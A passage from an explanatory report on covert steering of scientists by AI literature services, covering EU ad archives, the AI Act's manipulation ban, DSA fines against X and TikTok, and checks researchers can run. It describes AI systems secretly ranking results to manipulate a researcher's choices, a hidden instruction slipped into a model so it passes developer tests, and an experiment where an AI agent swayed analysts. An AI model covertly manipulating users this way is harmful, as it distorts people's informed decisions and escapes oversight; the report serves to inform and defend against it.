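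OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT. Researchers could use it to find any advertisements the firm bought for its compound, but not a private agreement to rank failed trials higher, unless OpenAI treated that agreement as advertising and disclosed it.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the practice must also cause or be likely to cause "significant harm".

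A secretly slanted literature service might meet the first part of this test. Brandt could argue that she would have chosen the larger drug trial if she had seen the successful trials. Significant harm would be harder to prove, because she still has a funded project and a reasonable scientific question. Patients might be harmed, and the Act counts harm to other people, but a regulator would have to show that the drug was likely to work and that no other team would have tested it in time. If the firm had only tempted her with interesting problems elsewhere, even the claim that it impaired her decision would be weak.

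The AI Act also exempts AI systems that developers create and release solely for scientific research and development. The exemption is meant to protect research, but a company might claim it for a system that suggests hypotheses to laboratories. It would be harder to claim for a general chatbot or a commercial search tool that doctors and students also use.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. This category mainly covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and a campaign aimed at one pharmacologist would not obviously qualify. The code also applies to the company that makes the model. If a literature service added a hidden instruction to another company's model, the developer could have passed every test and still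 not know about the instruction.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine for breaking the DSA. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under The DSA* lists three failings: a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers who wanted public data. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for the archive and for researchers' access. By the end of August 2026, the Commission's fines under the Act totalled €870 million, including €550 million for AliExpress.

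The case closest to steering concerns TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the "For You" feed breaks the law by repeatedly showing people material similar to what they have already watched, including videos about sadness or body image. According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they want. TikTok can still contest the finding, but it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if the final decision goes against it.

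The finding shows that the Commission is willing to challenge the signals a recommender uses. But the influence it objects to is a side effect, and the harm is to the wellbeing of children and vulnerable adults. The Commission did not need to prove that TikTok intended this harm. Someone who complained about Brandt's feed could also make a case without proving intent, but would have to identify a harm that the Act recognises.

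The TikTok case also shows that giving users a control may not solve the problem. The Commission found that the app's "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, adds that a control can have a measurable effect, but a smaller one than users expect. A button that let Brandt ask for fewer papers about the rival compound might also change her feed less than she expected.

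### Checks that researchers can make now

Researchers can check a feed themselves without waiting for a regulator. The most useful check is to find out how many relevant studies exist before relying on the few that the feed provides. Brandt could look in a trial registry or a recent systematic review, then read all the trials or a random sample of them. This advice rests mainly on the calculation with the five genuine studies, though real researchers would probably gain less than the ideal reader in that calculation.

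She could also repeat important searches with a tool from a different company, turning off personalisation where possible. In the comparison of cardiology searches, tools returned noticeably different papers, so a second tool should find some that the first left out. Different results would not show that either company was steering her, and two tools that used the same index might miss the same papers.

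Changing the order of a list takes little effort, and the lists of economics and physics papers provide unusually good evidence that order matters to scientists. Brandt could export her results and shuffle them before reading, or a literature service could do this for everyone. Shuffling cannot restore papers that the service left out.

Another option is to ask a service why it recommended each paper and what evidence points the other way. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and Kowald (2026), in *What Do Humanities Scholars Need?*, held focus groups that included 18 researchers who work with digital archives of medieval documents. Some wanted reasons they could verify, and one asked for recommendations that would challenge the direction of their research as well as ones that would confirm it. This suggests that some scholars would welcome these features, but the study couldn't test whether the features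 would protect them, because the archives had no recommender. A service that was steering Brandt could also give a true but incomplete reason for recommending a failed trial, such as that it was recent and relevant.

Before consulting an AI agent, researchers can write down which method or project they prefer and why. This may not stop the agent from influencing them, since stating a preference first did not protect the analysts in Anthropic's experiment. But they could use the written record to see how often they changed their minds and in which direction.

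A scientific society could pool papers from its members' feeds and detect a much smaller skew than Brandt could alone. If 50 members each donated 20 papers, the society would have 1,000 to compare with the full literature. When half the papers in the field support a hypothesis, a random sample of 1,000 would split 550 to 450 or more unevenly only about twice in 1,000 tries. This assumes that the members' papers are drawn independently. If the service sent everyone the same 20 papers, the society would learn no more than it could from one member's feed.

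Nobody has tested such a scheme on scientific feeds, but it would not require a platform's cooperation. The society would benefit from starting before anyone suspected a problem, because if a firm removed its bonus after three weeks, the donated feeds would still show what members had received during those weeks.
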